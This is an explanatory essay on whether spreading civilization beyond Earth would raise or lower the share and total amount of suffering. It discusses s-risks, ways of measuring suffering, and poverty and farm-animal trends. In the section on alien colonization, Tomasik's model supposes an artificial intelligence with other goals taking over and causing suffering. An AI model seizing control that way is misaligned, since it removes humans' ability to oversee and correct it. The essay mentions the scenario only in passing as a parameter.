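# Whether civilizational expansion raises or lowers the expected share of suffering

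## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some philosophers and futurists expect that if civilization spreads from Earth to other stars, people would have the power to shape their world and would leave little suffering in it. Others expect that far more beings would suffer, and in far more ways.

An optimistic forecast about the share of all experience that is suffering (the suffering share) and a pessimistic one about the absolute amount of suffering (total suffering) could both be right. For example, a civilization with a trillion times as many minds as Earth has now could make nearly all of them happy and still contain more suffering than all of history before it.

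In this debate, expansion means the spread of Earth-originating civilization beyond Earth together with a vast growth in the number of minds it creates or sustains. The important quantity is how many minds a civilization could run on the energy within its reach, so a research station on Mars would hardly matter.

### How large expansion could be

Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and plants store well under one percent of that, so life on Earth runs on less than one part in two hundred billion of the Sun's output. Animal brains and nerves, where any feeling presumably happens, use only a small part of that energy. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, concluded in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that biological life produces pleasure and pain at a very low density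 compared with what technology might allow. A civilization could capture more of a star's energy and also get more experience from each unit of it, by running minds on hardware far more energy-efficient than brains, and the two gains would multiply.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already quantified this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people in ordinary bodies, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. His larger estimate assumes that civilization uses the stars' energy for computing. Each star might then power 10⁴² operations per second. If a human brain requires 10¹⁷ operations per second, each star could run 10²⁵ human-like minds, which makes 10³⁸ lives per century across the supercluster.

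For comparison, Gottlieb (2023) writes in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years. At ten billion people per century, that allows 10¹⁷ lives. Bostrom's smaller estimate, which assumes ordinary bodies, is a million times that number for a single century.

These figures rest on guesses about engineering that nobody can check today, and the exponents could be off by a good deal. But even if the computing figure is a billion times too high, minds on computers would still outnumber people in bodies by a million to one.

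That is why digital minds take up so much of the literature. A digital mind is one that runs on computing hardware, if such a thing can have experiences. Besides energy, timing is a reason to think digital minds would make up most of the count. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, points out that making another planet habitable would take thousands of years at least, whereas he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most. Digital intelligence also would not be limited to planets that can support life, because it could turn almost any planet into computers.

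The forecast depends heavily on the "if" in the definition. DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that digital minds could suffer according to some theories of consciousness, and that philosophers dispute the point. According to Gottlieb, a creature can have welfare only if it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that creature. If computers cannot be conscious, a machine the size of a solar system would add neither suffering nor happiness, and the forecast would cover only people and animals with bodies. Their numbers could still be enormous, but they would be many orders of magnitude smaller than if digital minds counted, and wild animals would make up a much larger share of the total.

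### S-risks and the kinds of suffering

The pessimistic side of the debate centers on s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They judge significance relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, without counting happiness. In their example, an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy individuals in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones is an s-risk, even though it leaves only one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones. An s-risk can therefore occur in a future where the share of suffering is tiny, so an argument that s-risks are likely does not establish that most of the future, or even a noticeable part of it, will be bad.

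Other authors define s-risks somewhat differently. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) requires the suffering to be severe. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires it to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, which excludes factory farming even with tens of billions of animals a year. Gottlieb's definition differs most from the rest. He observes that nearly every life contains some suffering, so expansion increases the total just by adding creatures that can suffer. He does not want to call that a catastrophe, and reserves the term for scenarios in which lives on the whole go vastly worse than they otherwise would have. The mostly happy future with 10²⁵ unhappy members would probably not meet his definition. Two people who disagree about how likely an s-risk is may therefore have different events in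 mind.

Suffering on this scale could be accidental, instrumental or driven by conflict. Accidental suffering is suffering that nobody wants or needs. For example, settlers might stock a barren planet with plants and animals because they like forests, and most of the young animals would starve. Instrumental suffering comes with something useful to those in control, as when a laboratory tests a drug on mice. Conflict-driven suffering arises from rivalry between agents, as when a regime tortures captives to make its enemy give way. A larger civilization could repeat all of these with more victims. It could also have new kinds of victims, such as simulated animals, digital workers, or minds that one faction creates only to threaten another that cares about them.

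Tobias Baumann, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, classifies s-risks by what the responsible agents are trying to do. His incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal produces a lot of suffering that no one was aiming at. Those responsible either do not care or would prefer a painless method but will not make the sacrifices it requires. His examples include farming, animal experiments, and simulated worlds with sentient inhabitants that people might run for entertainment. This category covers both accidental and instrumental suffering, but the distinction still matters. A civilization that cares slightly about its victims might stop accidental suffering as soon as it noticed it, while instrumental suffering continues until someone finds an alternative or accepts the loss from stopping.

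In agential s-risks, somebody intends harm. Baumann lists sadism, hatred of outsiders, vengeance, and the threats and atrocities of war. Conflict-driven suffering mostly belongs in this category, and DiGiovanni includes clashes between artificial agents, even when they use suffering only as a tactic. The careers organization 80,000 Hours also classes "negative-sum strategic interactions" (contests that leave the parties worse off in total) as agential risks. But agential and conflict-driven suffering don't fully overlap. A dictator without rivals who torments prisoners for pleasure is an agential case without conflict. And when a state tolerates misery among its workers because treating them better would make it lose a race with its neighbour, the suffering is conflict-driven, but Baumann's scheme would class it as incidental.

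His last class, natural s-risks, requires no powerful agent. Wild animals go hungry, fall ill and get eaten without anyone causing it, and if the same were true on a great many planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. Baumann worries less about this class than about the others, since astronomers have found no life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. Expansion does not cause such suffering, and settlers might relieve it, though DiGiovanni adds that expansion would also put them in a position to cause much more. If people carry wildlife to other planets, Baumann classes the resulting suffering as incidental rather than natural.

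He presents all of these scenarios as informed guesses. He warns that those anybody has thought of may account for only a small fraction of the real risk, just as no medieval scholar could have foreseen the atomic bomb. This is a reason for humility about the total risk, but it does not obviously raise the expected share of suffering, because the future could also contain unforeseen sources of happiness.

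### Why different authors forecast different quantities

An author's moral view determines which quantity they try to estimate. On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, matters considerably more than creating happiness. Some versions give suffering more weight, others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering, and the strictest count only suffering. Symmetric views, of which classical utilitarianism is the best known, give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

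Gottlieb borrows a test from Althaus to locate a person between these positions. If you could create a new world in which a hundred people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, how many happy inhabitants would it need before you were willing to create it? The answer gives your exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Someone with a very high rate, or no finite rate at all, mainly needs a forecast of total suffering. Tomasik provides one and states that he is leaving happiness out. Someone with a rate near one to one needs to know how happiness will compare with suffering, which is much closer to a question about the suffering share. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, takes a position in between, allowing for his uncertainty about ethics by giving bads such as suffering around four to ten times the weight of goods.

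A suffering-focused reader and a classical utilitarian could agree on every estimate about the future and still disagree about whether to welcome that future.

### The debate since 2003

Bostrom's estimates came first, and he used them to argue that every century of delay in expanding forgoes an immense number of possible lives. In an essay he began in 2011 and revised for years afterwards, Tomasik asked how much suffering those lives would contain. Shulman's 2012 post turned from ordinary lives to matter arranged solely to produce the most pleasure (hedonium) or the most pain (dolorium) per unit of energy. He assumed by default that the two were equally efficient.

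In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) gave the optimistic case a mechanism by arguing that influence tends to pass to those who care about the distant future, and that their long-range aims are mostly altruistic. A later reply, *Should we expect the future to be good*, breaks his argument into premises and concludes that the answer is deeply uncertain because too many unknown factors interact for anyone to assign precise probabilities.

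The Center on Long-Term Risk began treating s-risks as a research subject in their own right in 2016, with the essay by Althaus and Gloor. Sotala and Gloor wrote about s-risks in a computer science journal in 2017, and Baumann published his typology in 2018. Also in 2018, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz took the other side, arguing that reducing the risk of human extinction has positive expected value. Jacy Reese Anthis replied to this line of thought in 2022, disputing the common assumption that human expansion is highly valuable in expectation.

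In the Forethought essays of 2025, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, William MacAskill argues that a truly flourishing future is a narrow target which civilization will probably miss even if it survives. This does not by itself support the pessimists, because a future can fall far short of the best one by lacking happiness, without containing much suffering. MacAskill expects the creation of bads to be less common than missed opportunities to create goods. On the ethical side of the dispute, Knutsson (2025) weighs astronomical suffering against extinction and against the failure to create anything good in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*.

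The literature is still small, and much of it consists of essays and blog posts that were never published in a journal. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than fifty people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. It guesses that such risks are much less likely than human extinction, but says this is hard to know with so little research.

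## Suffering share and total suffering

Anyone forecasting the suffering share first has to decide whether to measure the number of beings who suffer, the time they spend suffering, or the amount of suffering, including its intensity. These measures can give very different results for the same population.

### Measuring the share

The simplest measure is the fraction of beings who suffer. If this included everyone who ever suffers, it would be near 100 percent in almost any future. Counting only beings whose lives contain more suffering than happiness makes it easier to distinguish between futures.

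Measuring by time avoids that problem. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, proposed the U-index (for "unpleasant"), the fraction of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. They calculated it for 909 working women in Texas who had divided the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest negative feeling was rated higher than its strongest positive one. The average woman spent 17.7 percent of her time in an unpleasant state, and a tenth of the women accounted for 38 percent of the unpleasant time.

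The U-index leaves out intensity, so an hour of irritation in traffic counts the same as an hour of agony. Kahneman and Krueger accept this because people use rating scales differently, and their index only requires each person to rank her own feelings. The omission is more serious in a forecast about the far future, because much of the worry is about extreme suffering. The alternative goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who defined a person's happiness over a period as the sum of the pleasure or pain at each moment. S is the sum of the painful moments, each weighted by its intensity, and H is the same sum for the pleasant moments. The suffering share is S/(S+H).

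Suppose ten people are each awake for ten hours. Nine of them feel mild pleasure, at an intensity of 1, throughout. The tenth feels the same for eight hours and spends the other two in pain at an intensity of 50. By headcount, 10 percent of the group suffers. By time, suffering takes up two of the hundred hours, or 2 percent. Weighted by intensity, suffering totals 100 units and happiness 98, so suffering's share is just over 50 percent.

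The measures can also move in opposite directions. If a painkiller halves the tenth person's pain, but five of the others each get an hour-long headache of intensity 1, the headcount rises to 60 percent and the share by time to 7 percent, while the share by intensity falls to about 37 percent.

Intensity is hard to use because it requires a common scale for pleasure and pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on astronomical suffering points out that a ratio of happiness to suffering means little without a stated exchange rate, and it treats extreme happiness as about as good as extreme suffering is bad. If every unit of pain in the example counted tenfold, the share of suffering on the first day would be 91 percent. A multiplier that applies equally to all suffering changes the shares but not which of two futures has the higher one. If the multiplier grows with intensity, the order can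 change too.

Adding up suffering and happiness across species also requires deciding how much each species counts. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which humans, farmed animals and wild animals much like today's spread to other planets. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, the future came out good on balance because happy humans dominated the sum. When they used the square root of that number, small animals counted for more and the future came out bad. They had little confidence in several other inputs, any of which could have reversed the result.

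### The share can fall while the total rises

Total suffering is the share multiplied by the size of the whole, which is the number of beings for a headcount and the amount of all experience, S+H, for the intensity measure.

If a civilization grows from 10¹⁰ beings, 20 percent of whom suffer, to 10²⁰ beings, 0.001 percent of whom suffer, the share who suffer falls 20,000-fold. But the number who suffer rises 500,000-fold, from 2 billion to 10¹⁵. Because the population grew ten-billion-fold, the share would also have to fall ten-billion-fold, to one being in every fifty billion, to keep that number at 2 billion.

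So a forecast that total suffering will fall is a far stronger claim than a forecast that nearly everyone will be happy.

Poverty statistics show, on a small scale, how a share can fall while the total rises. *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement* (Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2002) cites World Bank figures showing that the number of people living on less than two dollars a day rose from 2.5 billion to 2.8 billion between 1987 and 1998, while their share of the population fell from 61.0 to 56.1 percent. *Headcount Poverty Comparisons* (United Nations Development Programme, 2005) calls the proportion of people who are poor the headcount ratio and their absolute number the aggregate headcount.

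Economists tend to say that poverty fell in such a case, while people who run soup kitchens tend to say it rose, because they see more people to feed. Chakravarty and colleagues trace the economists' view to an assumption built into the standard poverty measures. If two identical societies merge, these measures stay the same, even though the merged society has twice as many poor people as either had alone. Applied to suffering, this assumption implies that adding a second Earth exactly like the first would not make things worse. The share of suffering would stay the same, but total suffering would double.

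The disagreement has had political consequences. Ghana's poverty rate fell by about one percentage point a year between 1987 and 1991, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund presented this as a success for the policies they had recommended. Local critics pointed to the poor people they saw in the streets. Both sides had their figures right, because the number of poor people grew while the poverty rate fell.

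Chakravarty and colleagues propose a compromise index, which starts from the total deprivation of the poor and subtracts an amount that grows with the population. If nothing is subtracted, the index follows the total. The larger the subtracted amount, the more the index behaves like a share. One could build a similar index for suffering, but choosing how much to subtract would require a moral judgment.

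### A test for arguments about growth

Many arguments about expansion depend on how fast suffering grows compared with happiness. Let N be the number of beings, and suppose suffering grows in proportion to Nᵃ and happiness in proportion to Nᵇ. The ratio of suffering to happiness is then proportional to Nᵃ⁻ᵇ. As N grows, the suffering share falls if a is less than b and rises if a is greater than b. Total suffering falls only if a is less than zero.

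In the example of the civilization that grew to 10²⁰ beings, the exponent for suffering, a, is about 0.57, and the exponent for happiness, b, is about 1.01. The share of suffering drops sharply because a is well below b, but total suffering rises because a is well above zero. The World Bank figures have the same pattern. The number of poor people rose by 12 percent while the population implied by the figures rose by about 22 percent, so the value of a is close to 0.6.

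It helps to think about what would produce each value of a:

- If every new settlement has its own farms and every farm has suffering animals, suffering grows in step with the population and a is 1.
- If laboratories run painful experiments and then share the results with everyone, a civilization a thousand times larger might need only ten times as many experiments, in which case a would be about one third.
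- If the only suffering is that of wild animals on Earth, and nobody either helps them or takes them elsewhere, a is zero.
- If each faction torments some captives to put pressure on each of its rivals, suffering grows with the number of pairs of factions. If the number of factions keeps pace with the population, a is close to 2.

For a to be negative, a larger civilization would have to contain less suffering than a smaller one. This could happen if growth gave people the means to relieve existing suffering and created almost no new suffering. Arguments that people will become kinder, or that technology will make painless methods cheaper, usually support the claim that a is less than b, but they rarely come close to showing that a is negative.

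The exponents need not stay constant. Suffering might grow slowly for centuries and then jump when someone learns to build digital minds that can feel. If suffering is measured by headcount, the exponent *a* cannot stay above 1 for long, because the number of beings who suffer can't exceed the number of beings. It can stay above 1 if suffering is measured by intensity, since each being might suffer more than the last.

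### Dilution and elimination

The share of suffering can fall through dilution, which adds happiness while leaving the suffering in place, or through elimination, which removes the suffering. For the 10¹⁰ beings of whom 20 percent suffer, reducing the share to 0.001 percent by elimination would mean relieving all but 100,000 of the 2 billion who suffer. Dilution would leave all 2 billion as they are and add happy beings until the population reached 2×10¹⁴. The final share is the same, but dilution helps none of the beings who were suffering.

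The growth to 10²⁰ beings is a third possibility, in which suffering increases but happiness increases much faster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who defend a future with humanity in it, acknowledge that someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering may not want space colonization even if the ratio of good to bad becomes much better than it is today, because colonization would multiply the total amount of suffering.

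The mostly happy future in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, is an extreme case. Its unhappy beings outnumber the small civilization's 2 billion sufferers by 5 × 10¹⁵ to one.

Dilution can work on a much larger scale than elimination. People can remove only the suffering that exists or would otherwise come to exist, but they could keep adding happiness until they ran out of energy. If Earth holds all the suffering within reach, even eliminating all of it would remove an amount that is tiny on the scale of the stars. That amount would be outweighed if even a small fraction of the new minds created to be happy suffered instead.

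Expansion could reduce total suffering if the universe is already full of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate this effect using numbers they call wild guesses. They give a 20 percent chance that people will discover the universe already contains a great many beings or things that matter morally, and assume that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to relieving what is bad about their condition. They also assume that future agents will spend forty times as much on altruistic aims as on cruel ones. Spending on cruelty would then equal about 2.5 percent of altruistic resources and expected spending on relief about 5 percent, so expansion would remove twice as much suffering as it creates.

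This is one of the few arguments in the literature that total suffering would fall. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat the factor of two as an upper bound, since existing suffering might run out before the resources do. A bigger weakness is that the calculation includes only new suffering that somebody creates on purpose, and leaves out by-products of farming, research or labour, which are most of what the pessimists worry about. Adding a by-product term only slightly larger than the amount created by cruelty would reverse the result.

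### Two meanings of the expected share

Nobody knows which future will happen, so a forecast has to average over many possible ones. The two ways to do this can give quite different answers.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a small future with 10¹⁰ beings, of whom 1 percent suffer, and a 10 percent chance of a vast future with 10²⁰ beings, of whom 30 percent suffer. The expected share is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, or 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 30 percent = 3.9 percent. The share of expected totals is the expected number of beings who suffer, about 3×10¹⁸, divided by the expected number of beings, about 10¹⁹, which gives about 30 percent. The small future has almost no effect on this second figure, despite being nine times as likely.

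If only 0.1 percent of the beings in the vast future suffer, the expected share becomes 0.91 percent and the share of expected totals becomes about 0.1 percent, so the second figure is now lower. Either way of averaging can be more pessimistic, depending on whether the large futures are better or worse than the small ones.

The table shows what happens in both cases when expansion becomes more likely, with the chance of the vast future rising from 10 percent to 20 percent.

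| Suffering in the vast future | Chance of the vast future | Expected share | Share of expected totals | Expected number suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3.9% | about 30% | 3×10¹⁸ |
| 30% | 20% | 6.8% | about 30% | 6×10¹⁸ |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.91% | about 0.1% | 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.82% | about 0.1% | 2×10¹⁶ |

In both cases, doubling the chance of expansion doubles the expected number of beings who suffer. It raises the expected share in the first case and lowers it in the second. It barely changes the share of expected totals, because that figure already reflects the vast future almost entirely. Whether expansion raises "the expected share" therefore depends on which average is meant.

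The expected share counts each possible future once, however many beings live in it, so it describes what proportion of a future is likely to be suffering. The share of expected totals is more relevant to a classical utilitarian, who cares about amounts and therefore gives more weight to futures with more experience in them. This second measure is very sensitive to unlikely disasters. If a vast future has a 1 percent chance of being half suffering, the share of expected totals for vast futures of that size is at least about 0.5 percent, however happy the other 99 percent are.

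Neither average describes the typical future. In the first example, the most likely future has a suffering share of only 1 percent. The average can also be better than the typical future. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, expected happiness is probably greater than expected suffering, but most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures containing vast amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic because they expect the good futures to contain more net value than the bad ones contain net harm, not because they believe most futures will be good.

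### Lower than what?

Any claim that expansion raises or lowers suffering compares a future with expansion to an alternative. Tomasik argues that more computation would probably mean more suffering unless the density of suffering in it were "exceedingly low." Judging this claim requires knowing the threshold the density would have to fall below.

He makes the remark about a case generous to the optimists, in which every planet within reach has suffering wildlife and the settlers are committed to helping it. Even then he expects total suffering to rise, because life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy. The Sun puts out over two hundred billion times the energy that life on Earth runs on. A civilization that used all of that output to run minds would cause more suffering than Earth's wildlife does now, unless it caused less than one two-hundred-billionth as much per unit of energy.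 If its hardware also produced more experience per unit of energy than brains do, the suffering share would have to be lower still. Relieving wildlife around other stars does not help much, because the same comparison applies at each star.

Measuring the effect of expansion requires comparing it with a future in which civilization stays on Earth. Today's Earth is the natural baseline for asking whether life will improve, but it can't isolate the effect of expansion, because Earth will change whether or not anyone leaves it. Suppose the suffering share is 20 percent today, would fall to 5 percent if people stayed, and would fall to 10 percent if they spread. With expansion, the share would be lower than it is today but twice as high as it would have been if people had stayed.

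The amount of suffering in an Earth-bound future depends mostly on animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying habitat, and they expect this to continue. If most wild animals have bad lives, this decline alone would leave an Earth-bound future with less suffering than the present. People might also learn to improve the lives of the remaining animals, as they already do on a small scale with vaccinations. Factory farming could end, though that is far from certain. These changes would make it harder for expansion to improve on an Earth-bound future than on today's Earth. It would be harder still for expansion to result in less total suffering, since an Earth-bound civilization has only one planet to fill.

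The remaining alternative is that other civilizations would colonize the same region of space if humans did not. The human contribution would then be only the difference between what humans would do there and what the others would do.

### Would others colonize space instead?

To illustrate this case, Tomasik supposes that colonization guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonization by a random extraterrestrial civilization would cause 1 unit. Let P be the probability that extraterrestrials would colonize our region if humans did not. The expected suffering without human colonization is then P units, so human colonization causes less suffering in expectation if P is above 0.5.

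However, competition could erode human values, or an artificial intelligence with other goals could take over. Let Q be the probability of such an outcome, and suppose it would be as bad as colonization by extraterrestrials. The expected suffering from colonization from Earth is then 1 × Q + 0.5 × (1 − Q) = (1 + Q)/2. If Q is 0.5, this is 0.75, so human colonization is better only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 0.5 is too low for Q. If Q is 0.8, the threshold for P rises to 0.9.

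He then drops the assumption that a rogue artificial intelligence would be exactly as bad as extraterrestrials. Let h be the suffering it would cause, and suppose that extraterrestrials are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With Q at 0.5, human colonization is better only if P exceeds (h + 0.5)/(h + 1). If rogue systems cause no suffering, the threshold is 0.5. If they cause 1 unit, it is 0.75 again, and if they cause 10 units, it is about 0.95. The threshold rises with h because human colonization definitely carries the risk of a rogue system, whereas extraterrestrials add that risk only if they exist and reach our region.

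Tomasik finds it hard to defend a P above 0.75, since nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrials, although he concedes that some arguments imply a quite high value. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several widely differing opinions. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it more likely than not that we are alone in the part of the universe we could affect. MacAskill thinks one could reasonably give a 90 percent probability that other civilizations would settle the same solar systems. On Tomasik's numbers, with Q at 0.5, Ord's view implies that human colonization would increase total suffering, while a P of 0.9 implies a decrease.

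The value of P matters less if humans are not especially humane. The 2025 post proposes, as a starting assumption, that a civilization descended from humans would do about as much good or harm with its resources as any other. If so, both kinds of colonization cause 1 unit of suffering in Tomasik's calculation, and human colonization increases expected suffering unless others are certain to come, in which case it makes no difference.

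Brauner and Grosse-Holz think other colonizers would probably be worse. They reason that the values a person would hold after careful reflection depend partly on human culture and brain structure, so those values should overlap more with the values of humanity's descendants than with those of an alien species, or of another species that evolved on Earth after human extinction. The overlap matters a great deal because colonizers will have powerful tools for shaping the world to their liking. Several people who read a draft disagreed, saying they expected the values they would hold after reflection not to depend on being human.

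Someone who expects human expansion to be bad, and expansion by other civilizations to be even worse, cannot count on human extinction to keep the region free of suffering, because others may come. This possibility gives a pessimist a reason to see human survival as less harmful than it first appeared. For an optimist, it could make human survival seem either more or less valuable, because other civilizations could be worse than humans and still be better than an empty universe.

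The evidence that humans are unusually kind is thin. Tomasik says that people seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, but that they would naturally approve of the morals they grew up with. DiGiovanni, quoted in the 2025 post, weighs humanity's growing concern for outsiders against factory farming, genocide and a level of planned aggression unusual among primates. He concludes that arguments on either side can't be robust, because we have observed only one species that might colonize space. Human colonizers might even cause more suffering than others because, as Tomasik points out, they would be more likely to create minds like ours, which are the most likely to suffer in ways we recognize.

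Tomasik's calculation measures only suffering, so it does not settle which civilization would have the lower suffering share. His overall estimate that colonization is about 70 percent likely to cause more suffering than it prevents is also about total suffering. Human colonizers who caused half as much suffering as extraterrestrials would still have a higher suffering share if they created less than half as much happiness. If nobody colonized the region, its total suffering would be zero, but its suffering share would be undefined because there would be no experience to divide.

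The model Brauner and Grosse-Holz use separates the share of suffering from the total. One factor is how much worse the ratio of value to disvalue would be under other colonizers, a second is how much less of both they would create, and a third is the probability that they come. The second factor matters because a civilization with goals unrelated to ours might create few beings we care about, happy or unhappy.

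Suppose, for illustration, that human colonizers would create 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, a suffering share of 10 percent. Suppose also that the others who might colonize the region instead would create three units of happiness for each unit of suffering, a share of 25 percent. If they would create as much experience overall as humans, they would cause 25 units of suffering, and human colonization would reduce expected suffering if the chance of their coming were above 40 percent. If they would create only a fifth as much experience, they would cause 5 units of suffering. Human colonization would then double the region's total suffering even if the others were certain to come, although it would cut the suffering share from 25 percent to 10 percent.

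## What past growth did to the share of suffering

The human population has grown about eightfold since 1800, and farming, medicine and industry have changed how people and animals live. Nobody measured suffering or happiness in 1800, so any estimate of how this growth changed the share of suffering has to rely on substitutes such as poverty, early death and, for recent decades, surveys of how people feel.

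### People

Poverty has the longest data series. Moatsos's *Global extreme poverty* estimates how many people since 1820 could not afford a basic diet along with housing, clothing and heating. Their share of the world population fell from 76 percent in 1820 to 10 percent in 2018, but their number was almost the same in both years, at 757 million and 764 million. The exponent a from the growth test is therefore close to zero over the whole period.

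In between, the number of poor people rose and then fell. On these estimates, the share first dropped below half in 1956, when the world had about 2.8 billion people, so roughly 1.4 billion were poor. The share reached a quarter in 2001, or about 1.5 billion people, and only after that did the number halve. The early figures are shaky because Moatsos grades the data for every region in 1820 and 1870 as low quality.

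The World Bank draws its poverty line by daily consumption instead. Its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, based on new price data and better surveys. This raised the estimate of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, and the 1990 estimate by even more, so the measured decline became steeper. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The population meanwhile grew by more than half, so *a* is about −2.3. Growth in this case coincided with elimination as well as dilution.

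However, the number of people living below a higher poverty line, $8.30 a day, rose slightly between 1990 and 2022, from 3.7 billion to 3.8 billion, while their share of the population fell from about 70 percent to just under half. Whether the number of deprived people fell therefore depends on how severe deprivation must be to count, and there is no agreed threshold for suffering.

The decline may also be over. The World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless incomes grow faster. Mahler (2026) calculates in *Extreme Poverty* that if countries stay on their current paths, the share of people in extreme poverty will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people.

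Child mortality has fallen further than poverty. According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), about half of all children died before the age of 15 in nearly every past society that researchers have studied, from hunter-gatherers to imperial China. By 1950 the global figure was one in four, and it is now about 4 percent. The number of deaths has also fallen. If half of all children died, a world of one billion people with forty births per thousand would have lost about 20 million children a year. In 2024, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday, and another 2.1 million people died between the ages of 5 and 24. UN IGME, the group of United Nations agencies that produces these estimates, reports that both the rate and the number of under-five deaths have fallen by over 60 percent since 1990.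 The rate fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since then.

Population growth alone cannot explain the fall in child mortality. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the world population grew by about 0.04 percent a year, or roughly a hundredfold in total. About half of all children died throughout that time, so the number of dying children must have grown roughly in step with the population. The share fell only after people learned how to prevent disease and could afford to do it. For expansion to lower the share of suffering, something similar would have to happen again, because more minds alone will not lower it.

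Violence appears to have declined too, though the evidence for war is weaker than for murder. Manuel Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) found that homicide in western Europe fell from a few dozen killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. The region's population grew less than tenfold, so the number of murders fell along with the rate. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argued for a broader decline that included war and torture. But Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb's *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016) objects that the largest wars are so rare that several decades without one do not establish a trend.

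Surveys of how people feel come closer to measuring the share of suffering, and they show much less improvement. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues) compares people's ratings of their own lives in 2006–2010 with those in 2023–2025. Ratings rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41. Over the same years, negative emotions became more common in every region of the world, though positive ones are still twice as frequent.

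In 2024, 39 percent of adults surveyed by the polling company Gallup said they had felt worry during much of the previous day, 37 percent stress, 32 percent physical pain, 26 percent sadness and 22 percent anger. All five figures were much higher than a decade earlier. Helliwell and colleagues, however, report that anger has become less frequent everywhere since 2006–2010, which doesn't fully agree with Gallup's finding. For 2025, Gallup gives an index of 31 for negative experiences and 70 for positive ones. These indexes don't record how strong a feeling was or exactly how long it lasted, so a negative score of 31 doesn't mean that the share of suffering is about 31 percent.

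These global surveys go back only about twenty years, too short a time to tell whether people today are happier than people in 1820. In the United States, the General Social Survey goes back to 1972 and shows little change in happiness apart from a dip during the pandemic. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) discusses one possible explanation, that people get used to better conditions and return to roughly their earlier mood. If true, this would weaken the case that wealth lowers the suffering share. But it would not show that most people suffer more than they enjoy, since the mood they return to could be a happy one.

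The share of suffering among humans has probably fallen since 1800, because hunger, disease and the death of children have become less common, and these are bad for nearly everyone who goes through them. The size of the fall is much less clear, and the share may have risen slightly over the last two decades.

### Farmed animals

Global poverty could rise even if every country reduced its own poverty rate. Mahler explains that populations are growing by nearly 2.5 percent a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and by only 0.5 percent elsewhere. An average over several groups can get worse while each group improves, if the worst-off group grows fastest. The same can happen when the average includes animals.

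The number of land animals slaughtered for food rose from roughly 8 billion in 1961 to more than 80 billion a year now, mostly chickens, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization. The human population grew about 2.6-fold over that time, so a is about 2.4 for slaughtered animals relative to people. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that farms killed 124 billion fish in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990. The research organization Rethink Priorities estimates that around 440 billion shrimp and about a trillion insects are farmed each year, both with wide margins of error.

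These figures are annual deaths, and most of the animals live for much less than a human lifetime. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the number alive at any one time at three to four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish per living human.

Suppose that in the early 1960s, 30 percent of 3 billion people and half of 7 billion farmed land animals had bad lives, meaning lives with more suffering than happiness. Suppose that today, 10 percent of 8 billion people and 90 percent of 30 billion farmed land animals do. The last column adds 100 billion farmed fish today, 90 percent of them with bad lives, and assumes that fish farming was negligible in the 1960s. The animal counts are roughly realistic, but the percentages of bad lives are invented.

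| Weight of one farmed animal (human = 1) | Share with bad lives, 1960s | Today, without fish | Today, with fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 13% | 21% |
| 0.12 | 34% | 35% | 63% |
| 1 | 44% | 73% | 85% |

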